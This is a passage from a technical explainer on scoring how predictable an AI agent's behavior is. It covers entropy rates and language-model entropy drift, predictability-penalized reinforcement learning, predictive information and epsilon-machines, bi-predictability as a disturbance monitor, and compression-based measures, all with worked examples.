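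Using the full lists does not always reduce the variance. Suppose an agent turns left and stops with probability 1/3, and otherwise turns right and picks one of two doors at random. Its three possible runs are equally likely, so every run has a total surprise of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and a single run gives the exact answer. The entropies of the lists add up to 0.92 bits if the agent turns left and 1.92 if it turns right, so that estimate varies from run to run. Re and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the full lists reduce the variance. They also show how to combine the two estimates using a weight. With the optimal weight, the combined estimate never has more variance than the average of the surprises.

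For an agent that uses tools, the evaluator should count only the tokens the model writes and treat the tools' replies as given. The total for a run is then the causally conditioned entropy of the agent's text. This is an upper bound on the entropy of the agent's actions, often a loose one, because many texts lead to the same action. To get an action's probability, the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that produce it, including any reasoning the model writes first. The evaluator must also use the probabilities the agent samples from, after any temperature setting is applied.

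### Language models may have no stable rate

As a limit, the entropy rate is useful only if the entropy per step settles within runs of realistic length. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy per token of generated text rises sharply as the text gets longer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same rise in newer models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They had models continue Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to coding problems, and averaged the entropy at each position over 5,000 samples of up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose with position in the models' own text, while their average surprisal on human text stayed flat or fell slightly.

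Larger models drifted about as much as smaller ones on Wikipedia and stories, and somewhat less on code. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. A model occasionally writes an odd token, then must continue from text unlike its training data, and becomes less certain. Cao and colleagues simplify this process by assuming that a text never recovers once it contains a token that the model saw only once in training.

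For example, suppose a text derails with probability 0.001 at each token, and the entropy per token is 1 bit before derailing and 5 bits afterward. The average entropy is 1.4 bits at token 100 and 3.5 bits at token 1,000. The entropy rate is 5 bits because every text eventually derails, but someone who reads only the first hundred tokens would rarely see behavior that unpredictable. A plot of entropy against token position would be more useful to that reader than the entropy rate.

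Agents may drift less than this, or in the other direction. Cao and colleagues mainly studied models trained only to continue text, whereas most agents use models also trained to follow instructions. That further training lowered the entropy, and in the largest models the entropy fell below the model's average surprise at human text.

### Training agents to lower the rate

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, normally gives an agent no reason to be predictable. The entropy penalty that Jarne Ornia and colleagues subtract from the reward supplies one, and they call the method *Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. The penalty is proportional to the entropy rate, so the agent looks for a policy π that maximizes

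E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ] − k h(π)

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and k sets how much reward the agent should give up for predictability.

The entropy rate here measures the randomness of the sequence of states, which can include the surroundings as well as the robot. An agent can therefore lower it without making its own choices less random. In one test, part of the floor was slippery, and a robot crossing it had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. Agents with the entropy penalty consistently walked around the slippery part. In another test, agents could turn off moving obstacles with a switch, though using it slightly reduced their reward. The penalized agents learned to use it. Standard agents typically didn't avoid the slippery floor or use the switch.

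To train on the entropy rate, the method breaks it into a cost for each step. The *local entropy* of a state x is the entropy of the next state under the agent's policy:

l(x) = −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x)

Its long-run average is the entropy rate, by the same formula as for the two-state robot. But standard algorithms need a cost that depends only on the state and the action, and the local entropy also depends on the probabilities with which the policy would have chosen other actions. The method therefore uses a *surrogate*, the entropy of the next state once the action u is fixed:

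s(x, u) = −Σ P(y | x, u) log P(y | x, u)

The surrogate leaves out the policy's own randomness. Suppose the two-state robot's motors always work, and the robot chooses at random whether to drive or wait. Its choice determines the next state, so the surrogate is zero, although the true entropy rate is 0.56 bits. Now suppose the robot always tries to drive, but its motors stall one time in ten and then restart half the time. The robot makes no random choices, so the surrogate equals the true rate of 0.56 bits.

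In general, the average surrogate is never higher than the true rate, because knowing the action cannot raise uncertainty on average. The two are equal for a deterministic policy, where the state already fixes the action. A standard result also guarantees that some deterministic policy has the lowest possible average surrogate. Call that policy π*, and write h_s for the average surrogate. For any other policy π,

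h(π*) = h_s(π*) ≤ h_s(π) ≤ h(π)

So a deterministic policy that minimizes the surrogate also minimizes the true entropy rate. The policy must be deterministic because the robot with obedient motors has a surrogate of zero, the lowest possible value, however randomly it behaves. A remark in the paper extends the result to every policy that minimizes the surrogate globally, but this robot is a counterexample.

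The same argument works for the combined objective if the reward is also a long-run average. For the discounted reward above, Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove only that training with the surrogate reaches a local maximum, a policy that no small change would improve.

### Slower cars on the highway

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving in traffic. The agent earned rewards for keeping to a desired speed and lost them for collisions. The baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A lower score means a more predictable agent, and scores can be negative, as explained below.

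| Agent | Total reward | Length of run (steps) | Average speed | Entropy-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Penalty k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| Penalty k = 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.60 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| Penalty k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.61 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

The penalized agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. Their reward per step fell from about 0.77 to 0.71 with the strongest penalty, but their runs lasted longer, so their total reward was higher. Even the weakest penalty produced most of the change.

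Predictable driving was sometimes fast. At a roundabout, most of the complexity came from the roundabout itself, so agents with a strong penalty crossed it at a constant high speed to get out as soon as possible.

The penalty could also greatly reduce the agent's reward. In a simulation of a four-legged walking robot, the strongest penalty lowered the score from 0.52 to −6.44, but the average reward fell from 3,014 to 1,218. Another line of work limits the number of bits a policy may use, which is closer to compression. The simulations did not test whether people find any of these agents easier to predict.

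### The learned model behind the scores

A score that measured only the agent would not depend on how well anyone could predict the agent's behavior. The two-state robot's 0.56 bits is independent of predictive skill in a limited sense, because everyone who knows the policy and sees the same states will calculate the same figure. The scores in the highway table depend on the particular predictor used, because they are calculated from its errors.

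Positions and speeds are continuous, and the agent doesn't know the true probabilities of its next state. The method therefore trains a neural network f to predict the next state from the current state and action. It assumes that the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The score is the average logarithm of the squared error:

score = average of ln (f(x, u) − y)²

where y is the state that actually followed. The difference of 0.63 between standard PPO and the strongest penalty on the highway means that the typical squared error fell by about 47%, and the typical error by about 27%.

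This makes the score a measure of how well the network predicts the agent in practice. The walking robots' simulator adds no randomness after the start of a run, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues also scored versions of the agents that always took the average action of their policy. An observer who knew the physics, the policy and the exact current state could predict exactly what these versions would do next. Yet on a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, the standard agent scored 0.82 and the most heavily penalized one −0.97. These scores show that the second agent was easier for the network to predict, but they don't measure randomness in either agent.

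The Gaussian assumption can also give the wrong answer when an agent chooses between distinct options. Suppose a network predicts where the coin agent will be after it enters one of its two corridors. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the midpoint, inside the wall between them. Moving the corridors twice as far apart doubles the error and raises the score by ln 4 = 1.39, but an observer who knows the policy still has exactly one bit of uncertainty. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and may fail in problems like this, and note that their method would also work with other kinds of model.

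When the next state is nearly certain, the logarithm of the error falls toward minus infinity. This made training unstable, so in practice training penalized the variance of the error instead of its logarithm. The two penalties can rank agents differently. If one agent's variance is 1 at every step and another's alternates between 4 and 0.01, their average variances are 1 and about 2, but their average log variances are 0 and about −1.6. The first agent is more predictable by variance, and the second by log variance.

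### Why the units matter

For a continuous variable with probability density p, the usual counterpart of entropy is *differential entropy*:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has a differential entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²) nats.

Differential entropy, unlike ordinary entropy, depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a robot's stopping point varies with a standard deviation of one centimeter. In centimeters, σ is 1 and the differential entropy is 1.42 nats. In meters, σ is 0.01 and the differential entropy is −3.19 nats. Changing from meters to centimeters adds ln 100 = 4.61 nats, even though the robot's behavior is the same. In several dimensions, the change adds this amount for each dimension. A negative value means only that the stopping point is concentrated within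 a small part of one unit, not that the robot is more predictable than certain.

The highway scores are even more sensitive to the choice of units, because they use the logarithm of the squared error without the Gaussian formula's factor of ½. Changing from meters to centimeters multiplies the squared error by 10,000 and adds 9.21 to the score, which is more than ten times the difference between any two agents in the highway table.

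Choosing a unit is much like choosing an action alphabet. The robot's stopping points have an ordinary entropy of about 2.1 bits when sorted into bins one centimeter wide, and about 5.4 bits when the bins are one millimeter wide. The entropy grows without limit as the bins get narrower, so a continuous variable has no absolute entropy until someone decides how much precision matters.

Changing units does not affect comparisons between agents as long as all the agents use the same units, because every score shifts by the same amount. The highway result of 0.63 would be the same in meters or centimeters. A nonlinear change, such as recording the logarithm of speed, shifts the entropy by different amounts at different speeds and could change which agent looks more predictable.

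Another solution, which Jarne Ornia and colleagues mention, is to measure how far a distribution is from a reference. Relative to a uniform distribution over a ten-meter corridor, the robot's stopping point has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 5.49 nats, whether the evaluator works in meters or centimeters. But the result depends on the reference, and for a corridor twice as long it would be 6.18 nats. Measuring how much the past reduces uncertainty about the future requires no outside reference. This reduction is the difference between two entropies of the same variable, one without knowledge of the past and one with it, so the effect of the choice of units cancels.

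## Measuring predictive information and statistical complexity

*Predictive information*, also known as excess entropy, is the amount by which knowing the past of a process reduces uncertainty about its future. Unlike the entropy rate, it reflects how much an observer has to learn and remember to predict as well as possible.

For example, suppose one agent always repeats the same action, and another goes through a fixed loop of 16 different actions. Both have an entropy rate of zero. Predicting the first agent takes no memory. Someone who starts watching the second at a random moment is equally likely to see any of the 16 actions first, and has to find the agent's place in the loop and keep track of it to predict the rest.

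### Adding up what a short history misses

Predictive information is the *mutual information* between past and future:

E = I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

The next ten steps of the two-state robot have an entropy of 5.67 bits for an observer who has just arrived and 5.58 bits on average for one who has been watching, a difference of 0.09 bits. For the next hundred steps, the entropies are 55.84 and 55.75 bits, and the difference is still 0.09 bits.

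Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Synchronizing to the Environment*, reach the same quantity by another route. Let h(L) be the uncertainty about a step for an observer who has seen only the L − 1 steps before it. As L grows, h(L) falls toward the entropy rate h, and predictive information is the sum of all the overestimates along the way:

E = Σ (h(L) − h), for L = 1, 2, 3, …

On a plot of h(L), this is the area between the curve and its limit. The robot's area has a single term, 0.65 − 0.56 = 0.09 bits, because one observed step reveals the robot's state. The loop's area is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the loop's actions are logged as just two kinds, an observer needs several steps to find her place in the loop, but the area is still 4 bits as long as the pattern takes 16 steps to repeat. Crutchfield and Feldman call E the "cost of amnesia", since an observer who loses track of the process has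 E bits of extra surprise in total before she can predict as well as she used to.

Pure noise does not increase predictive information. If the robot picks one of two speeds at random whenever it drives, counting each speed as a separate action raises its entropy rate from 0.56 to 1.39 bits per step. Its predictive information stays at 0.09 bits, because past speeds carry no information about later ones. Merging actions can lower predictive information but never raise it.

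### The most and least predictable agents both score zero

An agent that always repeats one action has no predictive information, because there is no uncertainty about its next action for the past to reduce. The coin agent has none either, because its past actions don't help predict its next one. Yet the repeating agent has an entropy rate of zero, while the coin agent has the highest rate possible with two actions, so predictive information alone can't rank agents by predictability.

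To score highly, an agent has to be both varied and regular. Robotics researchers have used this as a reward. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, wanted robots to explore regular patterns of movement. The full quantity usually can't be calculated in practice, so they rewarded the mutual information between one sensor reading and the next:

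I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

The first term rewards diverse readings, and the second penalizes readings that are hard to predict from the one before. In one test by Zahedi and colleagues, a robot had to swing up a pole and balance it on a cart. Balancing the pole well keeps its angle nearly constant, which makes the robot very predictable and drives this reward toward zero. They generally advised against adding the reward to a task's own reward. Doing so greatly sped up learning only on hard tasks, where it also lowered final performance.

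The loop's value of 4 bits also depends on the observer not knowing where in the loop she starts watching. If she knows when the loop began and can count steps, she can predict every action before she sees any, so the predictive information is zero.

### Causal states and the memory a predictor needs

Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next, so a predictor can treat them as the same without losing accuracy. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form the *epsilon-machine* of the process, its smallest optimal predictor. *Statistical complexity* is the entropy of the causal states, weighted by how often each occurs. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) describes it as the amount of information that the machine's states store.

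The two-state robot has two causal states, "just drove" and "just waited". They occur 5/6 and 1/6 of the time, so the statistical complexity is 0.65 bits. (A switch with two positions can store a full bit, but here one position is much more common than the other.)

Two standard examples show why causal states are useful. In the *golden mean process*, a robot is equally likely to drive or wait after driving, and it always drives after waiting, so it never waits twice in a row. In the *even process*, a courier robot at its base either waits or leaves, with equal probability. Whenever it leaves, it drives one step out and one step back, so it always drives in blocks of even length.

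Each robot's action is a coin toss on 2/3 of its steps and forced on the rest, so both have an entropy rate of 0.67 bits per step. To predict the impatient robot, an observer needs only its last step. To predict the courier, she needs to know whether it has driven an odd or an even number of steps since it last waited, which may be arbitrarily long ago. If she remembers only the last ten steps, about one time in 32 she sees only driving and can't be sure whether the robot is at its base. Remembering more steps makes this rarer but never rules it out. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) note in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* that no Markov chain of any finite order can represent the even process. Its epsilon-machine needs only two states, "at the base" and "away".

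| Agent | Entropy rate (bits per step) | Predictive information (bits) | Statistical complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin agent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16-step loop | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Two-state robot | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Impatient robot (golden mean process) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Courier robot (even process) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Only predictive information differs between the last two processes. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, give it as 0.92 bits for both, but this is wrong for the golden mean process. The correct value is 0.25 bits, because the area for that process has only one piece, 0.92 − 0.67. Barnett and Crutchfield also report 0.25 bits.

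A one-step measure like the one used on the robots would rank the impatient robot and the courier in the wrong order. The mutual information between one step and the next is 0.25 bits for the impatient robot and only 0.04 bits for the courier, because most of the courier's regularity spans longer sequences of steps.

Statistical complexity is never lower than predictive information, and the gap can be large. An observer of the two-state robot keeps 0.65 bits in memory to gain 0.09 bits about the future. The gain is small because the robot has usually just driven, and knowing this raises the probability that it drives next only from 0.83 to 0.9.

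Statistical complexity can also be a misleading score because it can be much larger than predictive information. Suppose a robot repeats its last action with probability 0.51 and switches otherwise. Its actions are almost as random as fair coin flips, and its predictive information is about 0.0003 bits. But its two causal states are equally common, so its statistical complexity is one full bit. If the probability changes from 0.51 to 0.5, the two states merge and the complexity falls to zero. An evaluator would then give very different scores to two robots that are very hard to tell apart. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a more extreme case, a process that looks almost random but has very long-range correlations that improve prediction slightly. They write that processes generated by hidden Markov models typically have infinite statistical complexity and finite predictive information.

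### Regularities that look like randomness

An observer who misses a regularity will see it as randomness. Crutchfield and Feldman calculate by how much. Suppose an evaluator estimates the entropy rate by dividing the entropy of L-step runs by L. Once L is long enough for h(L) to settle, the estimate is too high by

E / L

For the 16-step loop, runs of 16 steps give 4/16 = 0.25 bits per step, although the loop has no randomness. Runs of 100 steps still give 0.04 bits per step.

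Using h(L) itself is more accurate, but it also overestimates the entropy rate when the window is too short. For the courier, the estimate is 0.79 bits from the previous two steps and 0.73 bits from the previous four, while the true rate is 0.67 bits.

An evaluator can also make the opposite error. Suppose she knows that the courier has 0.92 bits of predictive information and assumes that two-step runs are long enough to show all of it. Two-step runs have an entropy of 1.79 bits, so she would calculate an entropy rate of (1.79 − 0.92)/2 = 0.44 bits, and the courier would look more predictable than it is. Crutchfield and Feldman compare this to overfitting, where a model has more structure than the data support.

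A longer version of their work, *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001), lists other ways an observer can make a process look more random than it is. She may measure it inaccurately, collect too little data or lack the computing power to turn measurements into predictions. She may also describe it in unsuitable terms. For example, a square wave is perfectly regular, but describing it exactly as a sum of smooth waves takes infinitely many of them.

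A poor description can also create structure. Suppose a log records the coin agent's last two turns at every step. Successive entries share a turn, so the log has one bit of predictive information even though the agent has none. Garrone (2025), in *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity*, warns about both errors in a study of simulated caregivers and the older people in their care. A single ε-machine built from pooled, coarsely sorted data showed no memory. Separate machines for each pair did show some, mainly in a measure of walkability that Garrone encoded by the order of its values. The encoding changed along with the grouping, so the comparison doesn't show how much structure was lost through pooling.

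An observer who uses the wrong machine does even worse. Crutchfield and Jurgens analyze the case of an observer who uses the golden mean machine to interpret other processes. If she watches a robot that strictly alternates between driving and waiting, her surprise is one bit at every wait and zero at every drive. She averages half a bit of surprise per step, even though the robot's entropy rate is zero. If she watches the courier, her surprise becomes infinite the first time it waits twice in a row, because her machine assigns that sequence zero probability.

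Crutchfield and Jurgens call surprise "subjective" when it comes from an arbitrary model, and "intrinsic" only when the observer uses the process's own epsilon-machine and knows its current state. Intrinsic surprise is therefore still relative to an observer, but the process determines that observer once the action alphabet is fixed.

### Agents that respond to what they see

An epsilon-machine built only from an agent's actions can include memory that belongs to the agent's surroundings. The responsive robot waits only when someone is in its way, but its actions have the same statistics as the two-state robot's, so they give the same epsilon-machine, with 0.65 bits of statistical complexity. The responsive robot has no memory, and the machine's two states correspond to whether someone was just standing in the hall.

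Barnett and Crutchfield separate the two with the *epsilon-transducer*, which models how a process turns inputs into outputs. Two histories of inputs and outputs belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. The responsive robot's current view of the path determines its action, so its transducer has a single state and a statistical complexity of zero. Barnett and Crutchfield mention agents that act on what they perceive as one application.

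Suppose instead that a cautious robot waits for one extra step after its path clears. It has to remember whether someone blocked it on the previous step, so its transducer has two states. If people block each step independently with probability 0.3, the robot is in the second state 30% of the time and the statistical complexity is 0.88 bits. In an empty hall, the second state never occurs and the complexity is zero. The statistical complexity therefore depends on the robot's environment, even though the set of states depends only on the robot.

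### Bi-predictability and the coupling between agent and environment

A recent proposal puts the agent and its surroundings into a single score. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, define *bi-predictability* from an observation S, the action A that follows it and the next observation S′:

P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

The numerator is the information that the observation and action together carry about the agent's next observation. The denominator is the total entropy of all three.

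P can't exceed 0.5 because its numerator is at most the smaller of H(S′) and H(S) + H(A). These two quantities add up to the denominator, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum.

P averaged 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.02, across 21 trained agents controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Hafez and colleagues attribute the gap between this average and 0.5 to an "informational cost of agency", which arises because a responsive agent's actions depend on its observations. For comparison, they cite a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions and scored about 0.48.

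Much of this difference could come from the formula itself. If the statistics of the observations are steady, H(S) equals H(S′), and P is at most

H(S) / (2H(S) + H(A))

Any variety in the actions increases the denominator and lowers this limit. When actions have as much entropy as observations, the limit is 1/3, whether or not the actions depend on the observations. The pendulum's formula has no action term, so its limit is 1/2. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of responding to observations.

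Two familiar agents show that P doesn't measure how predictable an agent is:

| Agent | H(S) | H(A) | H(S′) | I(S, A; S′) | P | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-step loop, a different action in each of 16 rooms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Coin agent, which observes the corridor it has just taken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The loop is perfectly predictable and the coin agent is as unpredictable as an agent with two options can be, but both score 1/3. In each case the action determines what the agent will observe next, which raises P whether or not anyone could have predicted the action. Hafez and colleagues say that P describes how well agent and environment remain coupled, while the policy describes how the agent acts.

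Their second measure is closer to the agent's own predictability. It is the uncertainty about the next observation given the observation and action, minus the uncertainty in the reverse direction:

ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) = H(S′) − H(S, A)

With steady observations, this equals −H(A | S), the negative of the uncertainty about the agent's action given its current observation. The reported average of −0.56 therefore corresponds to 0.56 bits of uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty may come from rounding the data, because a policy that depends on an exact joint angle looks partly random to an observer who knows the angle only roughly.

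### Detecting disturbances with bi-predictability

Hafez and colleagues intend P mainly as an alarm for deployed agents. They froze the 21 policies and exposed each one to eight disturbances, for 168 trials in total. The disturbances were three levels of motor noise, two levels of sensor noise, two strengths of push on the torso and a 10% increase in gravity. A monitor calculated P, ΔH and the two conditional entropies behind ΔH over windows of 300 steps. It counted a detection if any of these four quantities moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average.

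| Signal | Disturbances detected | Median delay (windows) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four measures | 89.3% | 42 |
| P alone | 73.2% | 74 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

The fairest comparison is between P alone and reward, since the combined monitor had four chances to raise an alarm, and P still did considerably better. But the study did not test for false alarms on separate undisturbed runs, and the rule makes them likely. Each trial left about 700 windows after the disturbance began. If a measure followed a bell curve, about one window in 370 would cross the threshold by chance, or roughly two per trial. The windows overlap, so these crossings cluster and the real rate is hard to estimate. It is also unclear how many agents the result covers. The companion paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026), reports that five of the 21 were excluded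 from the detection analysis but gives the result for all 21.

If the detections are real, they confirm that P measures the coupling between an agent and its environment. Heavier gravity doesn't alter a frozen policy, so any resulting change in P comes from how the same policy interacts with a different environment. This helps an operator detect that something has gone wrong, but an evaluator comparing two agents can attribute a difference in P to the agents only if both worked in the same environment.

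The companion paper calls P "intrinsic to any interaction" because the bound of 0.5 follows from Shannon's definitions alone, and because anyone can calculate P from recorded observations and actions without access to the agent's internals. The bound holds for every choice of alphabet, but the value of P changes with that choice. Hafez and colleagues had to sort HalfCheetah's continuous readings into bins first. They used three bins per variable because four gave unreliable estimates. Bins holding equal numbers of readings gave flat results. They sorted the pendulum's readings into 16 bins.

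P also depends on how the log names actions. In the table above, the 16-step loop scores 1/3 because its log has a separate action for each room, such as "go to room 5". If the log records every move as "go to the next room", H(A) is zero and P rises to 1/2, although the agent makes the same movements.

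## Using compression as a measure of predictability

An evaluator can also score predictability by compressing a log of the agent's behavior and measuring how much it shrinks. The log shrinks a lot if the behavior is regular and hardly at all if it is random. The evaluator needs only one log and doesn't need to know the agent's policy.

### Turning predictions into short codes

Anyone who can predict a sequence can also compress it. An action that the predictor gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so the length of the compressed record is the predictor's total surprise. The usual method is *arithmetic coding*. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probability of each possible next action. It keeps the part for the action that occurred, divides that part for the following action, and so on.

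Suppose the two-state robot has just driven, and its next four actions are drive, drive, wait and drive:

| Action | Predicted probability | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drive | 0.9 | 0 to 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.729 to 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Drive | 0.5 | 0.729 to 0.7695 | 0.0405 |

The width of the final interval is the probability of the whole sequence, so the sequence's surprise is −log₂ 0.0405 = 4.6 bits. The code is a string of binary digits that identifies the final interval. Here 110000 works, because every binary fraction that starts with these six digits lies between 0.75 and 0.766. Someone with the same predictor can reverse the steps and recover the actions. Rounding up to whole digits adds less than two bits for the entire record, however long it is.

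A plain log of 10,000 steps of the two-state robot takes 10,000 bits. A predictor given the policy compresses it to about 5,575 bits, give or take 110 from run to run. A predictor given only how often the robot drives needs about 6,500 bits, and one that assigns even odds at every step saves nothing. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the expected compressed length under an imperfect model is the model's cross-entropy, which developers also minimize when they train language models. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) attributes compression performance almost entirely to the quality of the model's predictions.

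The equivalence also runs the other way. If a compressor needs ℓ(past) bits for the record so far, it implies a probability for each possible next action:

P(action) ∝ 2^(ℓ(past) − ℓ(past + action))

For example, if adding "drive" lengthens the compressed record by one bit and adding "wait" lengthens it by four, the weights are 1/2 and 1/16, and the predicted probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9.

Even a compressor built for ordinary files can predict an agent's behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) let trained agents choose the first 15 actions of a run in simulated robots. They then sampled the remaining actions according to how little each would add to the record's compressed size under LZ4, a common compression program. On running tasks with repetitive gaits, this earned almost as much reward as sampling from a neural network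 trained on the agents' actions.

### The shortest possible description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a record x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A short program can print "left" 10,000 times, so the fixed agent's record has low complexity. The coin agent's record almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows this by counting programs. There are too few short programs to output more than a small share of the possible records. Fewer than one in a million records of fair coin tosses have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the record.

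For a known policy, the average Kolmogorov complexity of a record is at least the entropy of the run, and exceeds it by at most the length of a program that calculates the policy's probabilities and decodes the record. For an observer with limited computing power, a record's complexity can be much lower than its apparent entropy, because a short program can produce pseudorandom actions that no practical observer could predict.

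No program can calculate K for every record. If one could, a short program could use it to search all possible records and print the first whose K is above a million bits. But that search program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the record it prints can't have a K that high.

An evaluator can still find an upper limit on K. A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that outputs the record, so K is at most their combined length. Lower limits are much harder to find. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal proof system has a constant L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above L, and they add that L is often no more than a few thousand. An evaluator can therefore prove that a long record is simple by producing a short program for it, but can't prove that a particular long record is nearly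 random.

### Why the choice of language matters for short records

The shortest program depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

where C depends on the two languages but not on the record. The reason is that an interpreter for one language, written in the other, lets any program run in both, so translation never costs more than the length of the interpreter. As a record grows, C becomes negligible per step. This looks like a score that belongs to the agent alone, at least once the evaluator has fixed the action alphabet.

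For short records, however, C can be larger than any difference in complexity between agents. An evaluator could even design a language to favor a particular record. For example, the evaluator could modify an ordinary language so that the one-digit program "0" prints a certain 100-step record of the coin agent, and every other program is a "1" followed by ordinary code. The coin agent's record would then have a complexity of one bit, and the fixed agent's complexity would rise by one bit, so the coin agent would look more predictable. The theorem would still hold, because C would be large enough to include the bits needed to store the 100 coin tosses.

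No honest evaluator would choose that language, but ordinary languages also differ. Suppose C is 2,000 bits, and an evaluator compares two agents with rates of 0.56 and 0.65 bits per step. Changing the language could raise one total by 2,000 bits and lower the other by 2,000, so the ranking is safe only if the totals differ by more than 4,000 bits, which takes about 43,000 steps. The office agents in Yagubyan's experiment typically made two or three calls per run, choosing from ten tools. Three calls contain at most 10 bits, so the tool names in all 190 runs of one model contain at most roughly 1,900 bits.

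### Compressing a record by copying

Many practical compressors use a method by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv that looks only for repetition, rather than searching for the shortest program. At each point, the compressor finds the longest stretch of upcoming actions that also appears earlier in the record. It writes down how far back to go, how many actions to copy and which action comes next.

Take twelve steps of the two-state robot, with A for driving and B for waiting: AAABAAABAABB. A simple version that copies only from actions already encoded works as follows:

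| Entry | Steps back | Actions copied | Next action | Stretch covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | A | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | A | AA |
| 3 | – | 0 | B | B |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | A | AAABA |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | B | ABB |

With four bits for each number and one for each action, the five entries take 45 bits, almost four times the length of the original. Copying saves space only in longer records. If an agent always drives, each copy is about twice as long as the one before, so 14 entries cover 10,000 steps. At 29 bits each, they take about 400 bits. The coin agent's copies grow far more slowly, because a long run of coin tosses rarely repeats an earlier one.

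If the statistics of an agent's behavior are stable, the number of bits per step in the compressed record slowly approaches the entropy rate as the record grows. The compressor needs no information about the policy. To put a compressed file's size on the same scale as the entropy rate, Garrone multiplies the size in bytes by eight and divides by the number of recorded symbols.

Compressed size in bits per step can mislead for reasons unrelated to the agent. For example, gzip adds 18 bytes, or 144 bits, of headers and checks to every file. On a 100-step record, an agent that always takes the same action would therefore score more than 1.44 bits per step, even though a fair coin flip has only 1 bit of entropy.

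Measured predictability also depends on how far back the compressor can look and which patterns it can detect. Garrone notes that gzip mainly finds short-range patterns, while LZMA, another compressor, also finds distant ones. Suppose an agent repeats a routine of 40,000 actions, each of which its designer drew at random from 256 options, and the log uses one byte per action. Gzip can copy only from the last 32 kilobytes, so it finds almost nothing to copy, and the compressed log still takes about 8 bits per action. After many repetitions, LZMA would compress the same log to nearly zero bits per action.

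### Separating the model from what it leaves unexplained

A *two-part code* describes a record by first giving a model of the behavior and then using that model to encode the actions. The *minimum description length* principle recommends the model H with the shortest total:

L(x) = min [L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)]

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the other term is the surprise that remains. For 10,000 steps of the two-state robot, with each probability given to two decimal places, the totals are roughly:

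| Model | Model description (bits) | Actions (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every step | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| How often the robot drives | 7 | 6,500 | 6,507 |
| Depends on the last step | 13 | 5,575 | 5,588 |
| Depends on the last two steps | 27 | 5,575 | 5,602 |

The totals omit the decoding software, which all four models share. Remembering the last step saves over 900 bits, while remembering one more step adds 14 bits and saves nothing. The best model depends on the length of the record as well as the agent, because at this precision the one-step memory offsets its extra 7 bits only after about 70 steps.

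Adding a model's own size to the size of the data it compresses can change which predictor scores better. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. But the model's parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, and including them raised the Llama 2 result to 1,408.9%. *Prequential coding* avoids counting the parameters by starting with an untrained model and training it on the data during compression. The evaluator counts the size of the training program instead, and the model's poor early predictions add extra surprise at the start of the record.

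Whether to include the model's size in the compressed length depends on who will use the score. If every operator already has the same language model, its size doesn't affect how well they can predict an agent, so it can be left out. The score should include the model's size when an observer has to learn the agent's habits from the record.

### Three meanings of compressibility

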